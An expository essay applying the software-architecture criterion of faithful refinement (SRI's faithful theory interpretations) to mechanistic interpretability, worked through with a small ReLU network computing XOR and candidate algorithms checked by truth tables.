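# Whether a mechanistic account of a neural network can be a faithful refinement of its behavioural specification

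## Behavioural specifications, mechanistic accounts and refinement

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple numerical units whose settings are learned from data, so nobody writes down in advance how it should do its task. A behavioural specification is a statement of which outputs the network must or may give for which inputs, and it leaves out how the network produces them. A mechanistic account is an algorithm that researchers claim the network runs, together with a map from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work, aims to produce such accounts.

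Both descriptions concern the same system, so they should fit together. In formal methods, the part of computer science that applies mathematical proof to programs and hardware, a lower-level description refines a higher-level one if it keeps everything the higher level requires. Work on software architecture adds a stricter standard, faithful refinement, in which the lower level also adds no fact that the higher level could have stated in its own vocabulary. Whether a mechanistic account can meet this standard for a behavioural specification is partly a question of logic and partly one of what experiments on networks have found.

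### Inputs, outputs and what lies between them

Formally, a behavioural specification is a relation R, a set of (input, output) pairs. A pair belongs to R exactly when the output is acceptable for that input. If each input has exactly one acceptable output, R is a function, but an input can have several. For example, "Return a prime divisor of n" accepts 2, 3 or 5 when n is 30. A specification can also leave out some inputs. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, write specifications as a precondition and a postcondition. A program that starts in a state satisfying the precondition has to stop in a state satisfying the postcondition. If it starts in any other state, the specification doesn't restrict what it does.

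Some of the formal-methods literature uses "behaviour" in a wider sense than we do here. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) treats an execution as a sequence of states, and a behavioural property as any condition that a single execution either satisfies or doesn't. A program is correct if every possible execution satisfies the properties its designers want. One of Lamport's examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The greatest common divisor of the two current numbers stays the same at every step, and this is a behavioural property in his sense. A behavioural specification in our sense covers only inputs and outputs, so it would include the right final answer but not that intermediate fact.

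Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The most common such function may be the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is the unit's activation. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs only from the one before. The whole network is therefore a composition of functions, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, with one function per layer.

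Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on any input exactly. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, this is a strange starting point for a science, because researchers know essentially everything about the network at the lowest level and still don't understand it. They lack a shorter description in more useful terms. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest thinking of the learned weights as implementing an algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Reverse engineering then means breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each, and testing the proposal.

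Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic account into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is the algorithm. In their example, a vision network recognises rectangles using some modules that detect edges, others that detect right angles, and a last component that checks that there are four right angles. The "where" ties the algorithm to the network. For each variable of the algorithm, it picks out a group of neurons and a function, called an abstraction map, that takes their activations to a value of the variable. Every value must correspond to at least one possible pattern of activations, or the algorithm would contain values the network could never realise. Without the "where", the account would describe a way to recognise rectangles but would not be about this network in particular.

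One cannot safely guess what a network has learned from its good behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

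### Three levels and two questions

The specification, the algorithm and the network are distinct. Lamport distinguishes the first two in ordinary programming, where he wants engineers to decide what a program should do, and then how it should do it, before they write any code. In interpretability, the network takes the place of the code and already exists, so the researcher has to find the algorithm afterwards.

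Two questions follow. The first is whether the algorithm refines the specification. Both are abstract objects, so the answer doesn't depend on the network, and for a small enough task one can check it with a table. The second is whether the network refines the algorithm. Answering this requires the map, and nearly all the empirical difficulty lies here, because either a wrong algorithm or a wrong map can produce a poor fit.

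Specification, algorithm and network correspond roughly, in that order, to the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal or binary, and follows a procedure suited to that form, such as adding the lowest digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of cogs or silicon.

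The correspondence with Marr's levels is only rough. Marr's computational level also includes the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate, and a bare set of input-output pairs includes neither. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign both the network's matrix multiplications and their execution on chips to the implementation level, whereas "the network" here means only the mathematical function. The required relation between levels also differs. He et al. want Marr's levels to be consistent with one another and to constrain one another, whereas refinement requires one level's description to imply another's. Consistency is weaker than implication, because the claims that a cash register works in binary and that it contains silicon are consistent, but neither implies the other.

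### Refinement as implication

A lower-level description refines a higher-level one if the higher level allows everything the lower level does. Lamport writes both descriptions as logical formulas, so "T refines S" means that T implies S. In the input-output case, an algorithm A refines a specification R if, for every input x that R covers, the pair (x, A(x)) belongs to R. For example, a routine that always returns the smallest prime divisor refines "return a prime divisor", and so does one that always returns the largest. Cavalcanti and colleagues likewise describe refinement as a reduction of the choices that a specification leaves open or, equivalently, as the relation that holds when the new program satisfies every specification the old one satisfied.

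If a specification allows exactly one output for each input it covers, refinement cannot narrow the choice of outputs any further. Every algorithm that refines it gives the same outputs on those inputs, so the algorithms can differ there only in the steps between input and output.

Wayne's *Specification Refinement* gives an example of refinement failing. Two threads each have to add one to a counter that starts at 0. In the abstract version, each thread does this in a single step, and the counter ends at 2. In the more detailed version, a thread first copies the counter into a temporary variable and later writes back the copy plus one. If both threads copy the 0 before either writes, both write 1 and the counter ends at 1. The abstract version never permits this, so the detailed version is not a refinement of it. Wayne then adds a lock so that one thread must finish writing before the other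 can copy, which makes the detailed version a refinement.

Notice that the abstract version has no temporary variable and no lock. That doesn't count against the detailed version, because implication runs in one direction only: every behaviour of the implementation has to be a behaviour of the abstract version, while the implementation can lack some of the abstract version's behaviours and can have extra properties of its own. Ordinary refinement puts no limit on these extras. (The strict criterion does put a limit on them, which is the reason for having it.)

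The two levels often use different vocabularies, so the implication needs a translation between them. In Lamport's example, a program called Add sets z to the sum of two natural numbers x and y. A lower-level program, AddS, does the same with sequences of digits, lowest digit first, so that ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ represents 321. Let Val be the function that maps a sequence to the number it represents. If we replace each numerical variable in the formula for Add with Val of the corresponding sequence, and rename the flag that marks the end of the run, the formula for AddS implies the resulting formula. For example, given ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ and ⟨3, 2⟩, AddS produces ⟨4, 4, 3⟩. Applying Val to all three sequences gives 321 + 23 = 344, as Add requires. Lamport treats a change of data representation as substitution and the refinement itself as implication.

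He then describes a lower-level program that adds digit by digit and keeps a carry. It takes many steps where Add takes one, but it is still a refinement because, under the translation, one of those steps counts as Add's step and Add's variables stay unchanged during the others. A deep network probably resembles this program more than it resembles AddS, since several layers may carry out what the algorithm treats as one operation.

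Lamport calls such a translation a refinement mapping. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, define it as a function from the states of the lower level to the states of the higher level that maps steps to steps and allowed behaviours to allowed behaviours. The "where" of a mechanistic account similarly maps activations to values of the algorithm's variables. The network refines the algorithm if what the network computes, read through this map, always obeys the algorithm's rules. As Wayne mentions in a footnote, a failed check strictly shows only that this particular mapping doesn't work, and another might. I expect this to matter more for networks than for programs, because the engineer who wrote both levels of a program usually has a good idea of how they correspond.

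Refinement is also transitive, a property Cavalcanti and colleagues list among its basic laws. If the network refines the algorithm and the algorithm refines the specification, then the network refines the specification. The reverse inference fails because a network and an algorithm can both give exactly the specified outputs without the network running that algorithm.

### A network small enough to check by hand

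The specification for the running example is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two bits x and y and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest type, a perceptron, cannot compute XOR. A perceptron in effect draws a straight line through the plane of inputs and outputs 1 on one side of it, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1).

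Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin present the following network, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, with two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x + y)
- h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise

In their version, the output unit also applies a ReLU and there is no threshold. This makes no difference on the four inputs that matter, because h1 − 2·h2 is never negative there.

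| x | y | x + y | x + y − 1 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is XOR, so the network refines the specification. The network produces real numbers and the specification is about bits, so the 0.5 threshold converts one into the other. The network also accepts inputs that the specification doesn't cover. With x = y = 0.4, h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0, so the output is 0.8, which counts as 1. The specification has no entry for 0.4, so this output is neither right nor wrong.

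Now for the algorithms. Here are three candidates, each with its own intermediate variables:

- A1 computes p = (x or y) and q = (x and y), and returns "p and not q".
- A2 computes r = (x and not y) and s = (y and not x), and returns "r or s".
- A3 computes the ordinary sum t = x + y, and returns 1 if t = 1 and 0 otherwise.

| x | y | p | q | A1 | r | s | A2 | t | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
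| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three compute XOR, so all three refine the specification. Lamport treats two descriptions as the same algorithm, for purposes of correctness, when they have the same executions. By that standard these are three different algorithms, because on the input (1,1), A1 passes through the values 1 and 1, A2 through 0 and 0, and A3 through the single value 2. The specification gives no reason to prefer any of them as an account of the network above. Only the values of h1 and h2, together with a choice of map, could provide one.

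### Three senses of "faithful"

Much of the literature on these questions uses the word "faithful", but not always in the same sense. In software architecture, a refinement is faithful if the lower level adds no facts that the higher level could have stated. Faithfulness in this sense is a relation between two descriptions that either holds or fails.

Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" for a fit between an explanation and a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. Behavioural faithfulness, which they trace to a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, means that the explanation produces the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness means that it also goes through the same internal steps. They define this second kind as the extent to which the explanation's intermediate activations at each layer closely match the network's own, over some distribution of inputs.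 Both kinds can come in degrees. For instance, Méloux and colleagues score a circuit (a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour) by the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's.

An account can match a network's outputs without matching its internal steps, and it can match both without being a faithful refinement of the specification. A lookup table of the four XOR answers always agrees with the network's output but has no internal steps to compare. In the prime-divisor task, a network might always return the smallest prime divisor. A mechanistic account that gets every output and internal step of that network right implies that the answer for 30 is 2. The specification has the vocabulary to require this answer but doesn't require it, so the account adds a fact and is not a faithful refinement.

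From here on, "faithful" by itself has only the software-architecture sense. We use "circuit fidelity" for how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output, even where the original papers write "faithfulness". We say an algorithm "matches" the network when its steps agree with the network's internal steps.

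## The faithful-refinement criterion in software architecture

A software architecture describes a large program as a set of components and the connections between them, usually drawn as boxes and arrows. Engineers often describe one system at several levels of detail. An abstract diagram may show only that one component sends data to another, while a more detailed one shows the memory, calls and signals that carry the data. In 1995 Mark Moriconi, Xiaolei Qian and Robert Riemenschneider of SRI International proposed a test for whether the detailed description correctly implements the abstract one. In *Checking the Correctness of Architectural Transformation Steps via Proof-Carrying Architectures* (1999), Riemenschneider acknowledges that their test is stricter than usual and that not everyone wanted a stricter one.

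### Why ordinary refinement was too weak

The SRI group's main example is a pipeline, in which data passes through a row of components and each component sends its results only to the next. Designers choose this layout partly because it makes components easy to reuse. If the implementation adds a feedback loop from the last component to the first, it still contains every connection in the diagram, so it satisfies ordinary refinement. But an engineer who wants to change the last component will wrongly conclude from the diagram that nothing upstream depends on it, and a change that looks local may affect the whole system.

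The engineer relied on the absence of an arrow from the diagram. Ordinary refinement preserves the arrows shown but allows others to be added. The SRI group therefore adopt a completeness assumption: if a description neither states nor implies something at its own level of detail, its designers do not intend it to hold. For example, an abstract diagram of data flows doesn't mention memory locations, but readers shouldn't infer that the program uses no memory. They may infer that there are no data flows besides the ones shown, because the diagram describes the program at that level.

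Databases use a similar convention, in which a flight missing from the timetable is assumed not to exist. One way to formalise this for a database is to list every object. That won't work for architectures in general, because they can involve infinite types such as the integers, or systems that keep creating new processes while they run.

Others preferred the usual standard. In *Refinement of Information Flow Architectures*, which first appeared in 1997, Philipps and Rumpe (2014) accept any change to a system's internal layout that keeps its external behaviour within the original limits. By their standard, the feedback loop is fine if nobody outside the system can notice it. The disagreement is about what the diagram is for. The loop does no harm if people use the diagram only to predict outputs, but it does if they use the diagram to decide what they can safely change inside the system.

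### The two conditions

To make the test exact, the SRI group turns each description into a theory, which is a set of logical sentences that contains all of its own consequences. An arrow in the abstract diagram becomes an axiom such as Connects(c, out, in), which means channel c carries data from port "out" to port "in". A port is a point where a component sends or receives data. The general rules of the drawing style also become axioms, such as the rule that every component has at least one port.

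Let H be the theory of the higher-level description and L the theory of the lower-level one. Let I be a translation that turns each sentence of the higher-level language into a sentence of the lower-level language. The criterion has two conditions, which must hold for every higher-level sentence F:

- If F is in H, then I(F) is in L.
- If F is not in H, then I(F) is not in L.

A translation that meets the first condition is a theory interpretation. This is the ordinary standard of correctness, which Moriconi and Qian equate with the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's approach to proving implementations correct. If the translation also meets the second condition, it is a faithful interpretation and, in Riemenschneider's summary, the usual "if" becomes "if and only if". The lower-level description is then a faithful refinement of the higher-level one.

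A lower-level description violates the second condition if it contains an added fact, which is a claim that can be stated in the higher-level vocabulary but does not follow from the higher-level description. The feedback loop is an example, since "data flows from the last component to the first" can be stated in the vocabulary of pipelines. Lower-level content that the higher-level vocabulary cannot state is added structure, and the criterion allows any amount of it.

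Faithful interpretation extends an older idea from logic, the conservative extension, to levels that use different words. In the simplest case, the lower-level language contains the whole higher-level language, and the translation leaves every sentence unchanged. The translation is then a faithful interpretation exactly when L is a conservative extension of H, which means that L contains H and proves nothing new in H's own language. For example, a theory about Connects can be extended with a new predicate, Upstream, defined in terms of Connects. The larger theory proves many new sentences about what is upstream of what, but no new sentence about Connects alone.

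The second condition has an unintended consequence, because "F is not in H" is a weaker claim than "H contains the negation of F". Riemenschneider, in *A Simplified Method for Establishing the Correctness of Architectural Refinements*, points out that the theories of 1995 leave many questions open. In the compiler example below, the diagram shows no channel from the parser back to the lexical analyser, yet the theory of that diagram implies neither that such a channel exists nor that it doesn't. The second condition therefore forbids the lower level to imply that there is a channel, as intended, but also forbids it to imply that there is none. A lower-level description that explicitly ruled the channel out would fail the test, even though the completeness assumption was meant to rule it out too. The SRI group's examples avoid this problem because their lower-level theories leave the same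 questions open as their higher-level ones.

### From a channel to a shared variable

Their worked example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. The abstract description has four components and four channels:

- The lexical analyser splits the text into units called tokens and sends them to the parser.
- It also sends information about names to the analyser/optimiser.
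- The parser builds a syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of the program, and sends it to the analyser/optimiser.
- The analyser/optimiser sends a revised tree to the code generator.

In the detailed description, the tokens travel through a pipe, the information about names is stored in a table, and the tree is stored in a variable that several components can access. In the abstract theory, the parser is connected to the analyser/optimiser by a channel c, which runs from the parser's output port "out" to the analyser's input port "in". The detailed theory instead has a variable m and two call sites, which are places where a component accesses the variable. The parser writes to m at call site w, and the analyser reads from it at call site r.

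The translation has two parts. A name mapping pairs the objects, so that c becomes m, "out" becomes w and "in" becomes r. A style mapping translates the predicates:

| Dataflow description | Shared-memory description |
|---|---|
| x is a channel | x is a variable |
| Channel x can carry value v | Variable x can hold value v |
| y is an output port of component f | y is a call site of f, and it puts some value |
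| z is an input port of component f | z is a call site of f, and it gets some value |
| Connects(x, y, z) | Writes(y, x) and Reads(z, x) |

Everything else in a sentence, such as "and", "not" and "for every", stays the same. So I(Connects(c, out, in)) is "Writes(w, m) and Reads(r, m)". The detailed theory has both halves as axioms, so it implies the translated sentence.

To show that I is a theory interpretation, one translates each axiom of H and derives the result from the axioms of L. This is mostly routine. For example, the claim that channel c can carry any syntax tree becomes the claim that variable m can hold any syntax tree, which is an axiom of L. The ports need a little more care. The translation of "out is an output port of the parser" includes the claim that w puts at least one value, which has to come from the general rules of the shared-memory style because the axioms specific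 to this example only limit the type of the values that w puts.

The style mapping needs its own justification, because a derivation that relies on a poor translation proves little. Moriconi and Qian gave one in an earlier paper, using Lamport's temporal logic. They define a dataflow connection as one that may lose values or deliver them out of order. Their shared memory preserves order and loses nothing, so it satisfies the weaker requirements of dataflow. They also prove a fairness property, roughly that communication eventually takes place if it remains possible. An engineer can then reuse the mapping in any design that replaces a channel with a variable, changing only the names.

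### Proving that the lower level adds nothing

The second condition is much harder to check. Deriving a sentence shows that it is in L, but showing that a sentence is not in L requires proving that no derivation exists, and there are infinitely many sentences to consider. The SRI group therefore uses models instead of derivations. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, and a choice of which predicates hold of which objects, that makes every sentence of the theory true.

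The translation I turns higher-level sentences into lower-level ones. It also lets us turn any model N of L into a higher-level structure N*. N* has the same objects as N, and each higher-level predicate holds in N* exactly where its translation holds in N. For instance, Connects(x, y, z) holds in N* exactly when y writes x and z reads x in N. By construction, a higher-level sentence F is true in N* exactly when I(F) is true in N.

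Their method is to take an arbitrary model M of H and find a model N of L such that N* makes the same first-order sentences true as M (sentences built from "and", "not", "for every object" and so on). If this is possible for every M, the interpretation is faithful. This is because if F is not in H, then some model M of H makes F false. The matching N* also makes F false, so I(F) is false in N. Since N is a model of L, L does not imply I(F). Conversely, if the interpretation is faithful, a suitable N exists for every M. *How to Prove Faithfullness of Elementary Theory Interpretations* (Riemenschneider, 1997) is a working paper devoted to justifying this equivalence.

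The construction for the channel and the variable starts with any model M of the dataflow theory and keeps its objects, but treats the channels as variables. Then y writes x if channel x connected port y to something, and z reads x if channel x connected something to port z. The SRI group state that translating back recovers M exactly, so the interpretation is faithful.

This last step needs an assumption, such as a rule that each channel has one source and one destination. Suppose instead that a single channel connected y₁ to z₁ and y₂ to z₂. In the shared-memory model, y₁ and y₂ both write the variable, and z₁ and z₂ both read it, so translating back gives a connection from y₁ to z₂ that M may not have had. The translation of Connects records what writes the variable and what reads it, but not how they are paired. All four channels in the compiler obey the one-source, one-destination rule.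 But the two rules of the dataflow style that the SRI group write out do not imply it, so it would have to be among those they leave unstated. Without some such rule, the interpretation isn't faithful, because the sentence "a channel that connects y₁ to z₁ and y₂ to z₂ also connects y₁ to z₂" would be absent from H, while its translation would be a truth of pure logic and so belong to every possible L.

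### What the lower level can add

The variable and the call sites are new objects in a sense, but harmless because the translation treats them as the counterparts of the channel and the ports. The detailed theory also contains claims that have no higher-level equivalent. For example, "w writes m" is only half of the translation of Connects, and the dataflow language cannot express writing on its own. A lower-level description can also introduce entirely new subject matter. The SRI group mentions that it could specify part of the runtime environment, such as a replacement for the operating system's standard wrapper around remote calls.

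Suppose instead that the parser also has a scratch variable for its own use. Under the table above, every variable counts as a channel, so the detailed theory would now imply the translation of "there are at least two channels". Restricting the translation avoids this. In Riemenschneider's general definition, an interpretation includes a formula that specifies which lower-level objects "every" and "some" range over. In the simple example, all objects are in range because each one implements something in the abstract description. For the same lower-level system, the scratch variable is added structure if the translation leaves it out of range and an added fact if the translation includes it.

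An engineer could implement the feedback loop with a new kind of connection and then decline to relate that kind to anything in the abstract diagram. The SRI group concede that architects can get around the completeness assumption by adding unrelated concepts like this. They considered prohibiting such additions but decided that would be too restrictive for design and composition. They think the problem is unlikely to arise by accident, and their only real safeguard is careful scrutiny of each type of refinement.

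Sometimes, though, the distinction is legitimate. Consider a database transaction that involves several sites. At the abstract level, it is a single connection. The implementation may use a two-phase commit protocol, in which the sites exchange messages to establish that they are all ready before the transaction takes effect. If these messages count as data flows, the implementation has more flows than the abstract description and is not faithful. If the style has a separate category of "control" connections for them, the data flows match at both levels. So whether a refinement is faithful depends on the vocabulary as well as on the system, and someone has to choose the vocabulary. (The same choice arises when researchers decide which parts of a neural network correspond to the terms of a specification.)

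### Combining correct refinements

Engineers usually refine a large system in several stages and work on its parts separately, so it matters whether individually correct steps produce a correct whole.

Refinement can proceed in stages because applying one faithful interpretation after another is also faithful. Suppose I is a faithful interpretation of H in L, and J is a faithful interpretation of L in a still more detailed theory K. Then F is in H exactly when I(F) is in L, and I(F) is in L exactly when J(I(F)) is in K. The SRI compiler has a third level, in which a main program starts each component in turn, and applying the interpretations in sequence guarantees that this level is correct with respect to the original diagram.

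Combining two faithful refinements doesn't always produce a faithful refinement. Suppose A sends data to B in one architecture, and B sends data to C in another. In the first implementation, A writes a variable x and B reads it. In the second, B writes x and C reads it. Each implementation is faithful on its own, but the combined theory contains both "A writes x" and "C reads x", which under the translation means that A is connected to C. The abstract descriptions don't contain this connection. They don't imply it either, because the SRI group trepts dataflow as intransitive, so a flow from A to B and one from B to C do not amount to a flow from A to C. This is another case of the lost pairing, which happens here because the two channels have become one variable.

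For the combination to be faithful, the two translations must first agree on any sentences that both higher-level theories contain. Second, it must be impossible to infer anything new about the combined abstract architecture from the combined detailed one. This wording captures what the SRI group want, but their formula for it is weaker. Under the formula, any translated sentence that follows from the two detailed theories must also follow from the translated abstract theories. In the example, the translated abstract theories already contain "A writes x" and "C reads x", so the formula permits the new flow.

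Checking this for every combination would be tedious, so they offer a simple rule that they consider sufficient. The two abstract architectures may share only components, and the two detailed ones may share only what implements those components. The pipe for tokens and the variable for the syntax tree satisfy this rule, since they share only the parser. Under the rule, neither architecture can include global claims such as "there are exactly three connections", because such a claim may be true of each part but false of the whole.

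Engineers sometimes reuse a variable, usually to save time or space. In the detailed compiler, the parser writes the tree, the analyser/optimiser reads it and writes a revised version, and the code generator reads the result. Because all three use the same variable, there could be a new flow directly from the parser to the code generator. (The components of a transformer similarly communicate through a shared set of numbers, the residual stream.) The SRI group add constraints that let the analyser/optimiser start only after the parser finishes, and the code generator start only after the analyser/optimiser finishes. These constraints are intended to prevent the code generator from ever reading the parser's original tree.

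Constraining the order is sensible engineering, but it helps with the formal test only if the translation of Connects accounts for it. The published translation requires only that one call site writes the variable and another reads it, and the parser and the code generator satisfy this in any order. The SRI group also suggests splitting the variable into two fields and having each component access only the appropriate one, which makes an ordering constraint unnecessary.

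Because proofs of faithfulness are hard, they recommend proving a small library of refinement patterns once and reusing them. They applied this method to a 200,000-line FORTRAN power-control system for Tokyo Electric Power and needed twelve patterns, each used many times. This is decent evidence that the criterion is usable for systems people have designed in recognisable styles. A library doesn't remove every difficulty, since some changes are correct only in combination. Riemenschneider finds in *Correct Transformation Rules for Incremental Development of Architecture Hierarchies* that a rule for adding detail can be correct even if the detail doesn't always yield a correct refinement.

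### When the higher-level theory is complete

Riemenschneider later found a much easier way to establish faithfulness. He showed that if H is complete and L is consistent, every standard interpretation of H in L is faithful. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it contains either that sentence or its negation, and consistent if it never contains both. Completeness in this sense is a property of a theory, whereas the completeness assumption is a convention about how to read a description. An interpretation is standard if it translates predicate by predicate and preserves logical structure, as the one in the table does, so I(not F) is the same as not I(F).

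The proof takes an arbitrary sentence F that is not in H and shows that I(F) is not in L:

1. F is not in H, and H is complete, so "not F" is in H.
2. I is a theory interpretation, so I(not F) is in L.
3. I preserves logical structure, so "not I(F)" is in L.
4. L is consistent, so I(F) is not in L.

The argument needs each assumption. If H isn't complete, the first step fails, and L can settle a question that H left open. If L isn't consistent, it contains every sentence, including the translations of all the falsehoods.

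Any new fact added to a complete theory contradicts it. In the pipeline example, a complete H would contain "no data flows from the last component to the first". An implementation with a feedback loop would contradict the translation of that sentence, so it would fail the test for ordinary refinement. The second condition then follows from the first, and the extra strictness comes from the higher-level description instead of the test.

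To get complete theories, Riemenschneider changes what a diagram means. In 1995 the SRI group read it as a list of axioms. He now reads it as a picture of one particular mathematical structure of objects and relations, and takes H to be the set of all sentences true in that structure. Any such theory is complete, because every sentence is either true or false in a given structure. This reading also fits the completeness assumption better, since the absence of an arrow now makes "there is no such channel" true, which solves the problem of ruling out the channel from the parser to the lexical analyser.

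The proof for the channel and the variable then becomes a calculation, with no need to consider arbitrary models. The dataflow structure contains two components a and b, a channel c, two ports and a set of values. Its Connects relation holds only of the triple consisting of c, a's output port and b's input port. The shared-memory structure contains a, b, a variable v, two call sites and the same values. Translating back, as before, gives a structure whose only channel is v and whose only connection runs from a's call site to b's through v. If we rename v as c and the call sites as the corresponding ports, this is the original dataflow structure. (The paper prints the results for input and output ports the wrong way round, but its definitions give the right ones.) Because there is only one channel, the lost pairing doesn't affect the result.

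Under the new reading, one can't in general check the first condition by translating the axioms one at a time, because the set of all truths about a structure may have no finite list of axioms, and in some cases no computer program could even generate a suitable list. One has to compare the structures directly. Riemenschneider considers the change worthwhile, because the comparison is mostly calculation, while the old method required some ingenuity.

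An architectural description can rule out a particular connection without being complete, as long as it does so explicitly. Riemenschneider's 1999 paper describes a secure transaction-processing system in which no component may receive data above its security clearance. The abstract description links the components with secure channels, which enforce this policy. A more detailed one replaces a secure channel with an ordinary channel, a filter that removes forbidden data, and another ordinary channel. One axiom of the abstract theory is that everything flowing from a resource manager (a component that manages some data) to the application passes through the secure channel, with no other route. The translation of this axiom has to hold at the detailed level, so an implementation with a second, unfiltered route would fail even the ordinary test. Riemenschneider carries the abstract security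 proof down to the detailed level line by line without needing faithfulness. Faithfulness, the stricter criterion, matters when the reader infers that something is absent because the description doesn't mention it, as with the missing feedback loop.

Complete theories are not always available, because some descriptions deliberately leave questions open. The industry standard behind this transaction system specifies the types of components and how they fit together, but not how many resource managers there are. The sentence "there are exactly two resource managers" is true of some systems that meet the standard and false of others. Because the standard describes a family of structures, its theory can contain neither this sentence nor its negation, and the four-step proof doesn't apply. Riemenschneider can still use his method on a set of primitive patterns that generate the refinements in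 a formal version of the standard. But he accepts that it doesn't apply directly to descriptions of families, and for those one must separately show that the lower level doesn't settle any question the higher level left open.

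## Applying the criterion to a neural network

A behavioural specification for a neural network can fix the output for every input or leave some outputs open, as the transaction standard leaves open the number of resource managers. This difference largely determines what the faithful-refinement criterion can do for interpretability. Nobody appears to have published an application of the criterion to neural networks, so the translation and results below are this report's own argument, using the SRI group's definitions.

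Several papers on neural networks use similar words for other tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability as a search for algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies more readable networks trained to stand in for parts of a language model. It calls a stand-in faithful if, for every activation pattern in a chosen set, each of its outputs is within a small distance δ of the number it is meant to reproduce. Like other interpretability work, both papers compare an explanation with a network rather than with a specification.

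Other work borrows from formal methods in different ways. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for mechanistic interpretations based on abstract interpretation, a technique for approximating what a program does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses "refinement" to mean dividing a network into different parts without changing its function.

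### The specification and the network as theories

The XOR specification needs only one predicate, Gives(u, v), which means that input u gives output v. Its language has six names: 00, 01, 10 and 11 for the inputs, and 0 and 1 for the outputs. There are two general rules:

- The six names stand for six different objects, and there are no other objects.
- Gives relates only inputs to outputs, and every input gives exactly one output.

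The specific axioms are the four rows of the XOR table: Gives(00, 0), Gives(01, 1), Gives(10, 1) and Gives(11, 0). We call the resulting theory H₄ because it specifies the output for four inputs.

The network's theory, L₄, is about real numbers and pairs of real numbers. It contains ordinary arithmetic and the equations for the two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x + y) and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1). The translation from the specification's language to the network's is as follows:

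| Specification | Network |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | The pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| 0, 1 | The numbers 0 and 1 |
| "Every" and "some" | The same words, but ranging over only these four pairs and two numbers |
| Gives(u, v) | u is one of the four pairs, and either v = 1 and h1 − 2·h2 is above 0.5 on u, or v = 0 and h1 − 2·h2 is at most 0.5 on u |

For example, Gives(11, 0) becomes the claim that h1 − 2·h2 is at most 0.5 on (1,1), which is true because h1 is 2 and h2 is 1 there. The other three rows work the same way. The rule that every input gives exactly one output also holds after translation, because any number is either above 0.5 or not. So L₄ keeps everything in H₄, and the network's theory is at least an ordinary refinement of the specification.

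The restriction on "every" and "some" matters because on (1,1) h1 is 2, which isn't one of the specification's six objects. If "every" ranged over all the real numbers, the rule that there are no other objects would be false, and the network would fail even the ordinary test. The parser's scratch variable caused the same problem, and the solution is the same.

The specification's language is so small that one can apply the criterion by counting. There are four inputs and each gives one of two outputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible input-output tables. Any theory allows some of these tables and rules out the rest. A sentence follows from the specification if it is true in every table the specification allows, and its translation follows from the account if the sentence is true in every table the account allows. Therefore:

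- An account refines the specification if every table that the account allows is one that the specification allows.
- The refinement is faithful if the account and the specification allow exactly the same tables.

Faithfulness requires the account and the specification to allow the same tables. If the account rules out a table that the specification allows, it implies the translation of "the table is not this one", which can be written using only Gives and the six names. That sentence doesn't follow from the specification, so it is an added fact. The SRI group's method of matching models can be used to check faithfulness for theories that are too large to check in this way.

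### A specification that fixes every output

H₄ allows only one of the 16 tables. An account that refines H₄ cannot allow any other table, and a consistent account must allow at least one. A consistent refinement of H₄ therefore allows exactly that table, so it is faithful. This is a special case of Riemenschneider's result that a standard interpretation of a complete theory in a consistent one is always faithful.

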